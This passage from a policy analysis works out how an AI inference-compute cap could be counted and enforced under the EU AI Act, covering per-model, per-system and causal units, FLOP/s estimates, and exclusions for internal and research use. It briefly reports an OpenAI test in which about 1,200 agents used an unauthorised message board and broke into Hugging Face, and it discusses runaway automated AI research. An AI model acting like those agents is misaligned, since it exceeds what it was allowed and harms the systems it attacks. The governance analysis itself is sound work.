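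Even complete records may be hard to interpret. In a study by Zhang and colleagues that Nugteren cites, the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failed task only 53.5% of the time, and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Experts needed more than 30 hours and several rounds of discussion to label the records, and marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain. Inspectors enforcing a cap would have an easier task, because they would need to know which agents exchanged work and how fast each one was computing, but not whose mistake caused a failure. The harder part would be getting the records from every company in time.

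Nugteren recommends that agents carry verifiable identifiers and that companies keep structured logs of the agents' interactions. European standards bodies could develop common formats for both, and the AI Office could coordinate investigations involving several providers. She wants pilot projects first because the technology is at an early stage. If the technology worked, an authority could use the identifiers to list the agents in a group and the providers' usage records to estimate the group's total computation.

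Logs would be useful for counting even if people couldn't understand the messages. Nugteren warns that agents increasingly communicate through learned numerical representations instead of readable text, which makes oversight harder. An inspector checking a cap could still see that one agent had sent something to another, and when. But the inspector would struggle to tell whether the two were pursuing a shared purpose or exchanging routine data, so unreadable messages would hamper a rule based on shared purpose more than one based on influence.

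Nugteren suggests that the European Commission consider making agents above certain thresholds of autonomy or capability high-risk by default, by adding them to Annex III. She would consider whether an agent can start tasks without a prompt and how sensitive its tools are, since access to financial systems is very different from access to only a search engine. She builds on a proposal by Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo under which a high degree of autonomy would trigger high-risk status in any field. Article 7(1) of the Act lets the Commission add uses only within Annex III's eight existing areas, so applying the idea in every field would probably need new legislation.

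An autonomy threshold would bring more agents under the high-risk rules without necessarily grouping them, because it measures how independently each agent acts. All 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test could have exceeded such a threshold and still counted as 1,200 separate systems. A rule for deciding whether agents count as one system has to measure how closely they are connected.

### What final guidelines or a court ruling could settle

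The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 23 July 2026 as the closing date for consultation, and Legal 500 found no final version on 20 November. The Commission has moved faster on its transparency guidelines, publishing a draft on 8 May, eleven days before the classification draft. *Label Me This* (2026), an article by the law firm Jones Walker, reports that the final transparency guidelines appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November.

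The final classification guidelines could correct the reference in paragraph 90 and state whether agents lose the exemption just because they are connected. They could also explain "genuinely separable" with worked examples, preferably including one with several suppliers. The separate guidelines on Article 25 could identify the provider of a combined system, which would address much of BSA's complaint. A recruitment company would then know whether its agents form one high-risk system and who is responsible for them. A company running research agents would still not know how many systems its agents form, because the guidelines would cover only the uses in Annex III.

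The Court of Justice of the European Union could go further than the Commission's guidelines, which don't bind it. A case might begin when a national authority decides that a supposedly exempt component is part of a high-risk system and the component's provider challenges the decision. The national court could then ask the Court of Justice to interpret the Act. The high-risk rules for Annex III start to apply only in December 2027, so a ruling in such a case is unlikely before 2028.

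The Court could decide that case under Article 6 alone, by ruling on whether an authority may assess the parts together when it classifies their risk. Such a ruling could confirm or overturn paragraph 75 without changing what "AI system" means elsewhere in the Act. If the Court instead interpreted Article 3(1), its ruling would affect every provision that uses the term, and probably any cap that adopted the Act's definition.

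If the Court ruled that linked agents can form one system regardless of who supplies them, a cap on AI systems would cover much of what it needs to cover. Such a ruling is uncertain because the Act requires a system to be "designed to operate" with some autonomy and assumes that each system has a provider who developed it or had it developed. Both make it easier to count a group of agents as one system if somebody planned the group. However, the Court also considers a law's purpose, and could find that a narrow reading would make the safety rules too easy to avoid. Even then, its ruling would not bind OECD countries outside the EU, whose shared definition no longer includes the phrase "designed to operate".

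## What one deployment adds up to under each unit

The counting unit can determine whether a company exceeds the cap. Suppose a provider runs one model on 200,000 chips similar to Nvidia's H100, each with a rated speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. Together the chips could reach 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, twice Aguirre's proposed inference cap of 10^20. The provider uses 120,000 chips for its own chatbot and 40,000 for a coding product. The other 40,000 serve 1,000 business customers, each using 40 chips for its own AI system built on the model. The numbers in this example are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

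If the law caps each model, all 200,000 chips count toward one total, and the provider has to take half of them out of use. Closing the coding product and cutting off every business customer would not be enough, because the chatbot alone could reach 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is above the cap.

If the law caps each AI system, only the chatbot exceeds the limit. The coding product reaches 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s and each customer's system 4 × 10^16. The provider could comply by moving 20,000 chips from the chatbot to the coding product, without changing its total compute. It could also comply by dividing the chatbot into two equal products, perhaps one for work and one for home, with 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s each, and still serve the same people with the same chips.

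### The speed of one stream

Counting connected computation starts from much smaller amounts. A *stream* is one running instance of a model that produces one sequence of outputs, for one user or one agent. For each token it writes, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every *active* parameter, meaning every parameter it uses for that token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. If the invented model has 10^11 active parameters and writes 100 tokens a second, then:

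*One stream = 2 FLOP × 10^11 parameters × 100 tokens per second = 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s*

A user whose chat affects nobody else's would use one five-millionth of the cap. A group of 1,200 coordinated agents, about as many as used the unauthorised message board in OpenAI's test, would run at 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s if they all influenced one another, or about one four-thousandth of the cap. A group would need 5 million streams to reach the cap.

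### Nominal and delivered speed

The totals for the chips and for the streams measure different kinds of speed. The deployment's 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s is *nominal*, the speed the chips could reach if they never had to wait, while the stream's 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s is *delivered*, counting only the operations the chips actually perform.

Chips running language models spend a lot of time waiting for data, because they have to fetch the model's parameters and the stored record of the conversation from memory before writing each token. In calculations by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, this fetching takes longer than the arithmetic while a model is writing (*Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026).

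If the chips deliver 10% of their nominal speed, the 1,200 agents still perform 2.4 × 10^16 operations a second but now occupy 240 chips with a combined nominal speed of 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 1/400 of the cap. A cap on nominal speed would then limit a group to 500,000 streams instead of 5 million.

| What goes into the total | Nominal FLOP/s | Delivered FLOP/s at 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
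| The whole model | 2 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^19 |
| The chatbot | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^19 |
| Half the chatbot, sold as a separate product | 6 × 10^19 | 6 × 10^18 |
| The coding product | 4 × 10^19 | 4 × 10^18 |
| One customer's system | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^15 |
| 1,200 coordinated agents | 2.4 × 10^17 | 2.4 × 10^16 |
| One stream | 2 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^13 |

The model and the chatbot both exceed the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s at nominal speed, but nothing exceeds it at delivered speed. Even if the provider gave all 200,000 chips to a single project with a million connected agents, the chips would deliver only a fifth of the cap.

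*Keep the Future Human* uses both measures without distinguishing them. Its exact formula gives a delivered speed, while its cluster approximation gives a nominal speed. At 10% utilisation, the nominal speed is ten times the delivered speed, even when the whole cluster works on one task.

Nominal speed is easier to inspect, since an official can count chips and look up their specifications. But a company could do more work under a cap on nominal speed by keeping its chips busier. Epoch AI describes a common method called chunked prefill, in which chips process one user's prompt in the time they would otherwise spend waiting for data from memory while generating another user's answer. A cap on delivered speed would cover that extra work, but it would need reliable meters or logs.

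A chip also has several nominal speeds, because it works faster with less precise numbers. The H100's 10^15 FLOP/s is for 16-bit numbers. By Epoch AI's figures, a rack of 72 newer GB200 chips reaches 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers, or 10^16 per chip. Reaching the cap would take 100,000 H100s at the 16-bit speed, but only 10,000 GB200s at the 4-bit speed. A statute that capped nominal speed would therefore have to specify a number format.

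### How realistic the assumptions are

A large company can easily run a deployment of 200,000 chips. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for inference, enough for about 10^25 FLOP a day, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s delivered. If GPT-5 did nearly all of this work, a per-model cap would already have restricted it in 2025, even on the more lenient measure.

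Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 has between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters, so 10^11 (100 billion) is a reasonable middle value. Kimi K2.6, a leading open model in May 2026, has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Less is publicly known about the newest closed models. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

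The assumed 100 tokens a second is somewhat fast. Epoch AI's spot checks in May 2026 found 30–35 tokens a second for GPT-5.5, 40–45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50–60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting, Artificial Analysis gives 71 tokens a second on one page and 54 on another. Combining Epoch AI's range for GPT-5's size with speeds of 30 to 71 tokens a second gives between 3 × 10^12 and 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s per stream. The group of 1,200 would then use between 1/28,000 and 1/2,000 of the cap.

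The derivation's largest error probably comes from leaving out what agents read. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it reads, just as it does for each token it writes, and Epoch AI takes 25,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output as typical of coding agents. If an agent had to process all that input afresh and still averaged 100 output tokens a second, it would perform 26 times as many operations per second. In practice, services store and reuse the results of processing text that a model has already read. If they do this for 80% of the input, as Epoch AI assumes when it estimates the cost of coding agents, the multiplier falls to six. The 1,200 agents would then run at about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a 700th of the cap. Long inputs add further operations, because the model relates each token to the text before it.

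Other corrections lower the total. Agents often sit idle until a program they started finishes. The figure of 1,200 is also a total over several days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*), and the agents joined in batches, so fewer were running at any one moment.

Epoch AI assumed utilisation of 5% to 30%, based partly on its estimates for the open models Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, so 10% is plausible but towards the low end. In a later article, Epoch AI fitted a compute efficiency of 65% to test results. That figure applies only when arithmetic is the bottleneck, as it is when a model reads a long prompt.

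### A cap low enough to restrain 1,200 agents

To slow a group running at 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, legislators would need a cap of around 10^16 FLOP/s, ten thousand times lower than Aguirre's. If they applied that cap to each model or each system, it would limit a model or product to about 500 simultaneous streams.

Five hundred streams, each producing 100 tokens a second, generate 4.3 billion tokens a day. That is about a million messages at 4,000 tokens per message, the average Epoch AI uses for ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day by September 2025. The invented chatbot runs 600,000 streams at 10% utilisation, so under a cap of 500 streams per system, its provider would have to divide it into 1,200 products to keep serving everyone.

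If agents and chat users run similar streams, any cap that restrains 1,200 connected agents also restrains a chatbot with 1,200 people using it at once. Better data on parameters or utilisation would not solve this problem, since both affect agents and chat users alike. Agents that read long files use more compute per second than chat users, perhaps several times as much, but a popular chatbot has hundreds of times as many streams as the 1,200 agents.

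Under the causal definition, each ordinary chat would use a 500th of the same cap, so only groups of more than about 500 connected streams would have to slow down.

Even then, the averaging period would matter. When a user uploads a document of 128,000 tokens, the invented model performs about 2.6 × 10^16 operations to read it. If it does so in one second, it uses more compute for that user during that second than for the 1,200 agents combined when they write at full speed. Averaged over a minute, the rate is about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, far below the cap.

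The cap's level and unit therefore have to be chosen together. A per-model or per-system cap high enough for the most popular chatbot allows any single project the same amount of compute, and the pressure to raise it would continue. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year, and that demand appears to be growing faster. If a per-model cap kept pace with that capacity, it would be more than eleven times higher after two years, and so would the allowance for a project with a million agents. A causal cap could stay the same, because a popular chatbot's growth adds separate chats without making any of them faster.

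### Whether the cap needs to restrain such a group

A defender of Aguirre's figure can reply that 1,200 agents are the wrong test, because Keep the Future Human proposes the cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. Hacking by a few hundred agents is a matter for computer security and the company that runs them, and a speed limit is a poor tool against it wherever the limit is set.

The cap of 10^20 FLOP/s looks more reasonable in a scenario closer to what Aguirre fears. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI on only 6% of its compute. Each copy would think at 500 words (roughly 660 tokens) a second, fifty times human speed. If each had 10^11 active parameters, the million copies would together use about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, slightly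 above the cap. The forecast is speculative, and the parameter count is a guess.

But it leaves a lot of room below that. In August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. At 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s each, they would use 0.6% of the cap even if they all influenced one another, or about 4% with the sixfold correction for reading.

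Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI's inference compute could do the work of about 7 million people on tasks that AI can already do, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. It put the combined staff of the frontier AI companies at around 10,000. By the central estimate, a project could match the labour of those employees with 1.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a 600th of the cap. At the bottom of the range, it would need about 3% of the cap. Epoch AI calls the calculation speculative, and current AI can't do everything those employees do. But if a runaway could begin with a few tens of thousands of capable AI researchers working together, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would be too high to prevent it.

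Given that reply, the cap need not restrain the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the objection to capping each model or system still stands. A legislator who took the risk from automated AI research seriously might want a limit nearer 10^18 FLOP/s. Under the causal definition, that limit would allow 50,000 connected streams and leave chat users unaffected, but applied to each product, it would limit the invented chatbot to a twelfth of its present size.

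### What to measure

Most of the missing numbers are in the providers' records. For each model, a regulator would need the number of active parameters, how many new input tokens it processes, how many tokens it generates, and what share of their nominal speed its chips achieve. With these, anyone could replace the assumed 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s with a measured rate. The agents in OpenAI's test would be an obvious case to calculate, but OpenAI had Wijk and colleagues remove some figures related to transcript length from their report, citing intellectual property.

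The most useful measurement would be the share of a model's computation that belongs to its largest connected group. If the busiest project on a model used a thousandth of the total, a per-model cap would either be about a thousand times too loose for that project or restrict everyone else. If a company devoted most of its chips to one internal research effort, the per-model and causal totals would be nearly the same, and the simpler per-model count would be enough. The share could change whenever the provider reassigned chips, so regulators would have to keep measuring it.

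## Which inference falls outside the Act's definitions

The EU AI Act is a product law. Most of its duties begin when a company *places* a model or system *on the market* or *puts* a system *into service*. Placing on the market means first making the model or system available in the EU as part of a commercial activity. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use to a customer or for the company's own use. An inference cap would have to apply wherever chips run a model, whether or not anyone sells the result.

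How much inference a cap would miss depends on which parts of the Act legislators copy. The definition of "AI system" has no exclusions. In the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) points out that the definition doesn't distinguish between systems for customers and systems for a company's own staff. Most of the exclusions are in Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, so a separate law on inference could use the definition without them. But the definition of "general-purpose AI model" contains an exclusion, which would also apply to a cap on such models. A cap added to the Act would be subject to all the exclusions unless legislators provided otherwise.

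### What each exclusion removes

| Provision | What it concerns | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development | The system or model, and its output, from the whole Act |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before release or use | The activity, but not the product that results from it |
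| Article 3(63) | Models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market | The model, from the definition of a general-purpose AI model |
| Recital 97 | A provider's own model in purely internal processes | Only the duties for models |
| Article 2(3) | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | The system, from the whole Act |
| Article 2(12) | Free and open-source systems | The system, unless it is high-risk or falls under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules |
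| Article 53(2) | Free and open-source models without systemic risk | Only some documentation duties |

The exclusion in Article 3(63) ends once the model is placed on the market, but it is loosely worded. Recital 97 narrows it to models used for the *sole* purpose of research, development and prototyping. If a company uses an unreleased model both for experiments and to answer its lawyers' questions, the model is exempt on a literal reading of the article but not under the recital.

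The military exemption in Article 2(3) refers to AI systems and doesn't mention models. If a defence ministry builds a planning system for the army on a commercial language model, the system falls outside the Act, but the model's provider keeps its duties because the model is still on the market for everyone else. A per-model cap would need a rule on whether the army's computation counts towards the model's total. *Keep the Future Human* criticises the Act's limited reach, citing the military exemption and weak enforcement against US firms.

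The relief for open-source releases depends on the licence, not on how fast anyone runs the software. Keep the Future Human opposes exempting open-weight models from safety criteria and says regulators should assume that users will remove whatever safeguards they can. A speed limit in a model's software would be such a safeguard, so a cap on open models would have to work through the hardware or the companies that run it.

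### Agents that a company keeps for itself

AI companies often use their best models in-house before they release them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and cites a METR report from May 2026 that put companies' internal models about two months ahead of their public ones on average. A company could also keep a model to itself permanently.

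At the assumed speed per stream, the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal research and engineering platform would run at about 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s and occupy about 6,000 H100-class chips at 10% utilisation. These figures are only illustrative, because the speed comes from an invented model. The total is close to 10^18 FLOP/s, the speed above which Keep the Future Human would require companies to report a model's computation. The sixfold correction for text that agents read would raise it to 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, well above that threshold.

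It is unsettled whether the Act covers such a platform. The best argument that it does starts from Article 3(11), under which a provider puts a system into service by supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo reasons that a company does this when it gives staff in an EU office access to an internal system. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that Article 2(1)(a) still applies to providers established outside the EU, so the company's home country makes no difference.

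Two other provisions could have the same effect. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers located in the EU, which could include a developer whose EU staff use its internal agents. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign company whose agents do AI research abroad and whose staff in Europe then use the results.

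All of these routes depend on where people or companies are, or where they use a system or its output, rather than directly on where the chips are. If a US company ran 30,000 agents in an Irish data centre for engineers in California, it is unclear whether this would count as its "own use in the Union". The case would be simple under a cap imposed by the countries that host AI systems, because the computation would take place in Ireland.

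Whether the Act covers the model inside the platform is less certain. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that put *systems* into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Pistillo considers a broad reading in which a company places a model on the market by using it in its own business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give this reading some support, since their examples include a model "used for internal processes". But Pistillo doubts that the reading fits the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market", and it would leave little difference between that phrase and "putting into service".

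Pistillo is more persuaded by the argument that Recital 97's rule for companies that sell a system built on their own model also applies when they put such a system into service. The model would then count as being on the market. A model that runs 30,000 research agents is almost certainly part of a system, because agents need tools and permissions.

Another sentence in the same recital complicates that argument by exempting providers from the duties for models when they use their own models for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The exemption would probably cover agents that tidy up meeting notes, but not agents that write the training code for the company's next commercial model. The company could still argue that the coding agents aren't essential because engineers could do the same work more slowly.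 Both sentences are in a recital, so neither can override the Act's articles if a court reads those differently.

A cap that used the Act's rules could be arbitrary in what it counts. Suppose a company's agents run on an unreleased model on Monday, and the company starts selling access to that model on Tuesday. If the internal exemption covered the agents on Monday, the cap would start counting their computation on Tuesday, even though they do the same work on the same chips.

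### Research for science and research for products

A company might also claim the exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6) for its agents. The exemption applies only if the provider developed the system or model specifically for scientific research and development and puts it into service only for that purpose. A general-purpose model that also answers customers' questions does not qualify. Pistillo leaves open whether a research-only system built around such a model would be exempt, because the article exempts "AI systems or AI models". If the system were exempt and the model were not, a cap on systems would miss the agents' computation, while a cap on models could still include it.

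Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the resulting system or model reaches the market or enters service. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can extend to full-scale production.

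Applied to AI, this comparison would make both the size and the purpose of a project relevant. A researcher who trains a model with a deliberate flaw to study how the flaw behaves would be doing science, while an engineer who has agents look for ways to use chips more efficiently in training would be doing product research. By that standard, most work on a platform for building commercial AI would fall outside the exemption.

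Pistillo doesn't claim the comparison is conclusive. The Large Hadron Collider is a very large project without a product, and the EU's data protection regulation describes scientific research without mentioning its size. Purpose can also be hard to judge, because a learning method that begins as basic research may later become the foundation of a commercial model.

The one-tonne limit is a useful precedent for a cap because it ends a research exemption at a measurable quantity. Article 2(6) has no such limit, so a company could run a system built only for science at any speed and remain exempt. A cap would not need this exemption to protect small experiments, because they would stay far below the cap.

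Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. OpenAI's test in July 2026, in which agents broke into Hugging Face, could be exempt if the company had not yet released the model or put it into service. According to Pistillo, it is unclear whether the exemption covers every stage of development, from planning and pre-training to the later training that refines a model. That later training can involve a lot of inference, because developers may have a model attempt the same tasks many times and then reinforce the successful attempts.

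### How far the duties for systemic risk reach

The Act does cover some work inside AI companies, because Article 55's duties for models with systemic risk also apply during development. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how companies that sign it can meet these duties.

The Code's safety and security chapter, as Pistillo quotes it, contains several measures that bear on internal use:

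- Signatories assess risks throughout a model's life, and continue to develop, release or use the model only if they find the risks acceptable (Measures 1.2 and 4.2). The Code's definition of "use" includes use by the signatory itself.
- They report how a model has been used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models (Measure 7.1).
- They describe how they intend to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI (Measure 7.3).

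The chapter also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. The European Commission adds that providers' risk management must consider a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. A signatory with 30,000 agents working on its next model would therefore find it hard to leave them out of its report, if the Act covers the model they run on.

Pistillo warns against confusing a provider's duties before releasing a covered model with the question of whether the Act covers a model that stays in-house. If the Act doesn't cover that model, the Code can't extend the Act to it. The Code is also voluntary, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", because signing one doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

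The measures also concern risk rather than speed. A company could report what its agents do and explain why it considers the risk acceptable without stating how many operations they perform per second. The Commission could reasonably ask for that figure when examining a risk assessment, but it would have no limit to compare the figure with. A company that doubled the number of its agents would breach the Code only if the resulting risk were unacceptable or if it failed to assess or report that risk properly.

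### Who could be held to a cap

Keep the Future Human doesn't name the companies that would have to obey its caps, but it places liability on those who create, provide or host models, not on end users. In its example of enforcement, the hardware's "custodian" reports the total computation performed on it to a government agency. These passages suggest that developers and data-centre operators would bear most of the burden.

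The provider is the easiest of these to identify under the AI Act. It is also the best choice for an internal platform, because one company develops the model, runs the agents and can slow them down. A provider has much less control once other companies run copies of its model.

Deployers can decide how many agents to start, but an ordinary deployer knows only its own use. A law firm that buys access to a chatbot couldn't tell whether the chatbot's total inference compute was near a limit. Legislators could still require a deployer to cap a large group of agents it runs itself.

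Data-centre hosts can measure and cut off computation directly, but they have no role of their own in the Act. Article 3(8), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*, defines an "operator" as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A company that only rents out chips is none of these. If it also sells its own chatbot, it becomes the provider of that chatbot, but not of what its tenants run.

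EU legislators are already considering rules for this part of the industry. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* describes the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed in June 2026 to cover cloud and AI computing services and their infrastructure. Unlike the AI Act, the proposal would cover hosts as such. But it aims to increase Europe's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign cloud companies, so a limit on the speed of AI would fit awkwardly with those aims.

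### One supervisor for a company's model and systems

Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive authority over systems built on their provider's own model, such as ChatGPT. In the original *EU AI Act*, the article gave the Office powers to monitor and supervise these systems, but not exclusive authority over them.

The July 2026 amendments also extended the rule to groups of companies. If one subsidiary develops a model and another sells a chatbot based on it, the AI Office now supervises the chatbot even though the two have different providers. It also supervises AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model. The main exceptions are AI systems related to products such as machinery or medical devices, systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

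The Office has narrower authority over deployers. Under the European Union's new text, it supervises them only if they are also the system's provider or belong to the same group as the provider. National authorities remain responsible for the law firm that uses ChatGPT and for a hotel chain that builds its own booking assistant on OpenAI's model.

The test in Article 75 could suggest a new counting unit, although the article doesn't make a model and its systems a single legal object. A cap could add up the computation of every system that a group of companies builds on its own model. In the hypothetical deployment of 200,000 chips, the total would include the chatbot and the coding product, at a nominal 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, but not the 1,000 business customers' systems. The provider could no longer escape the cap by dividing its chatbot in two. But the total would still include millions of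 unrelated conversations, and the provider could start a new total by using another model.

Some of the Office's new powers would help enforce a cap. It can order a company to explain its AI systems and preserve data, and its officials can copy records during an inspection. They can enter premises only in the EU, but the Office can also inspect remotely. If a company under investigation offers commitments to ensure that it complies with the Act, the Office can make them binding. Such a commitment could conceivably limit the speed of the company's agents, but only to resolve a suspected breach of an existing duty.

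The Office may use the information it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. If legislators put an inference cap in a separate law, the authority enforcing it couldn't simply take over the Office's records on internal agents.

### Amendments that would close the gap

A small amendment to Article 2(1) could apply the Act to providers that put general-purpose *models* into service, including for their own use. This would remove the need to argue that an internal model is on the market. The amendment would still leave out pre-release testing, research-only systems and hosts.

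A more complete solution would be a new article that applied to anyone who ran AI inference above a set speed in the EU, or supplied the chips for it, whether or not they sold anything. It would have to state that Articles 2(6) and 2(8), the research exclusion in Article 3(63) and the open-source exemption don't apply to the cap. It could also explicitly mention internal use, as California's Senate Bill 53 does in requiring large AI developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. An explicit article would prevail over Recital 97, so companies could no longer rely on its exemption for internal processes.

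Legislators would also have to add data-centre hosts to the list of operators in Article 3(8) or create a separate duty for them. Hosts could start by reporting the total speed of each large cluster, and providers could explain which of their agents were connected. If the cap were in a separate law, legislators would also need to amend Article 75a so that the AI Office could share what it learned.

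Inference on chips outside the EU would still be hard to cap. The EU could require providers that sell there to keep their inference under the cap everywhere, but a company that sold nothing in the EU could ignore this. Aguirre's example uses control over hardware as well as market access. The US pause on the largest training runs would also cover foreign companies that do business in the United States or use chips made there. Countries that later join an international agreement would restrict exports of advanced hardware to countries that stay out.

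Military inference would be the hardest to include, because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states, and an amendment to the AI Act couldn't change that. Governments would have to limit their own computation, probably under an agreement that included the United States and China, and let outsiders verify that their military data centres complied.
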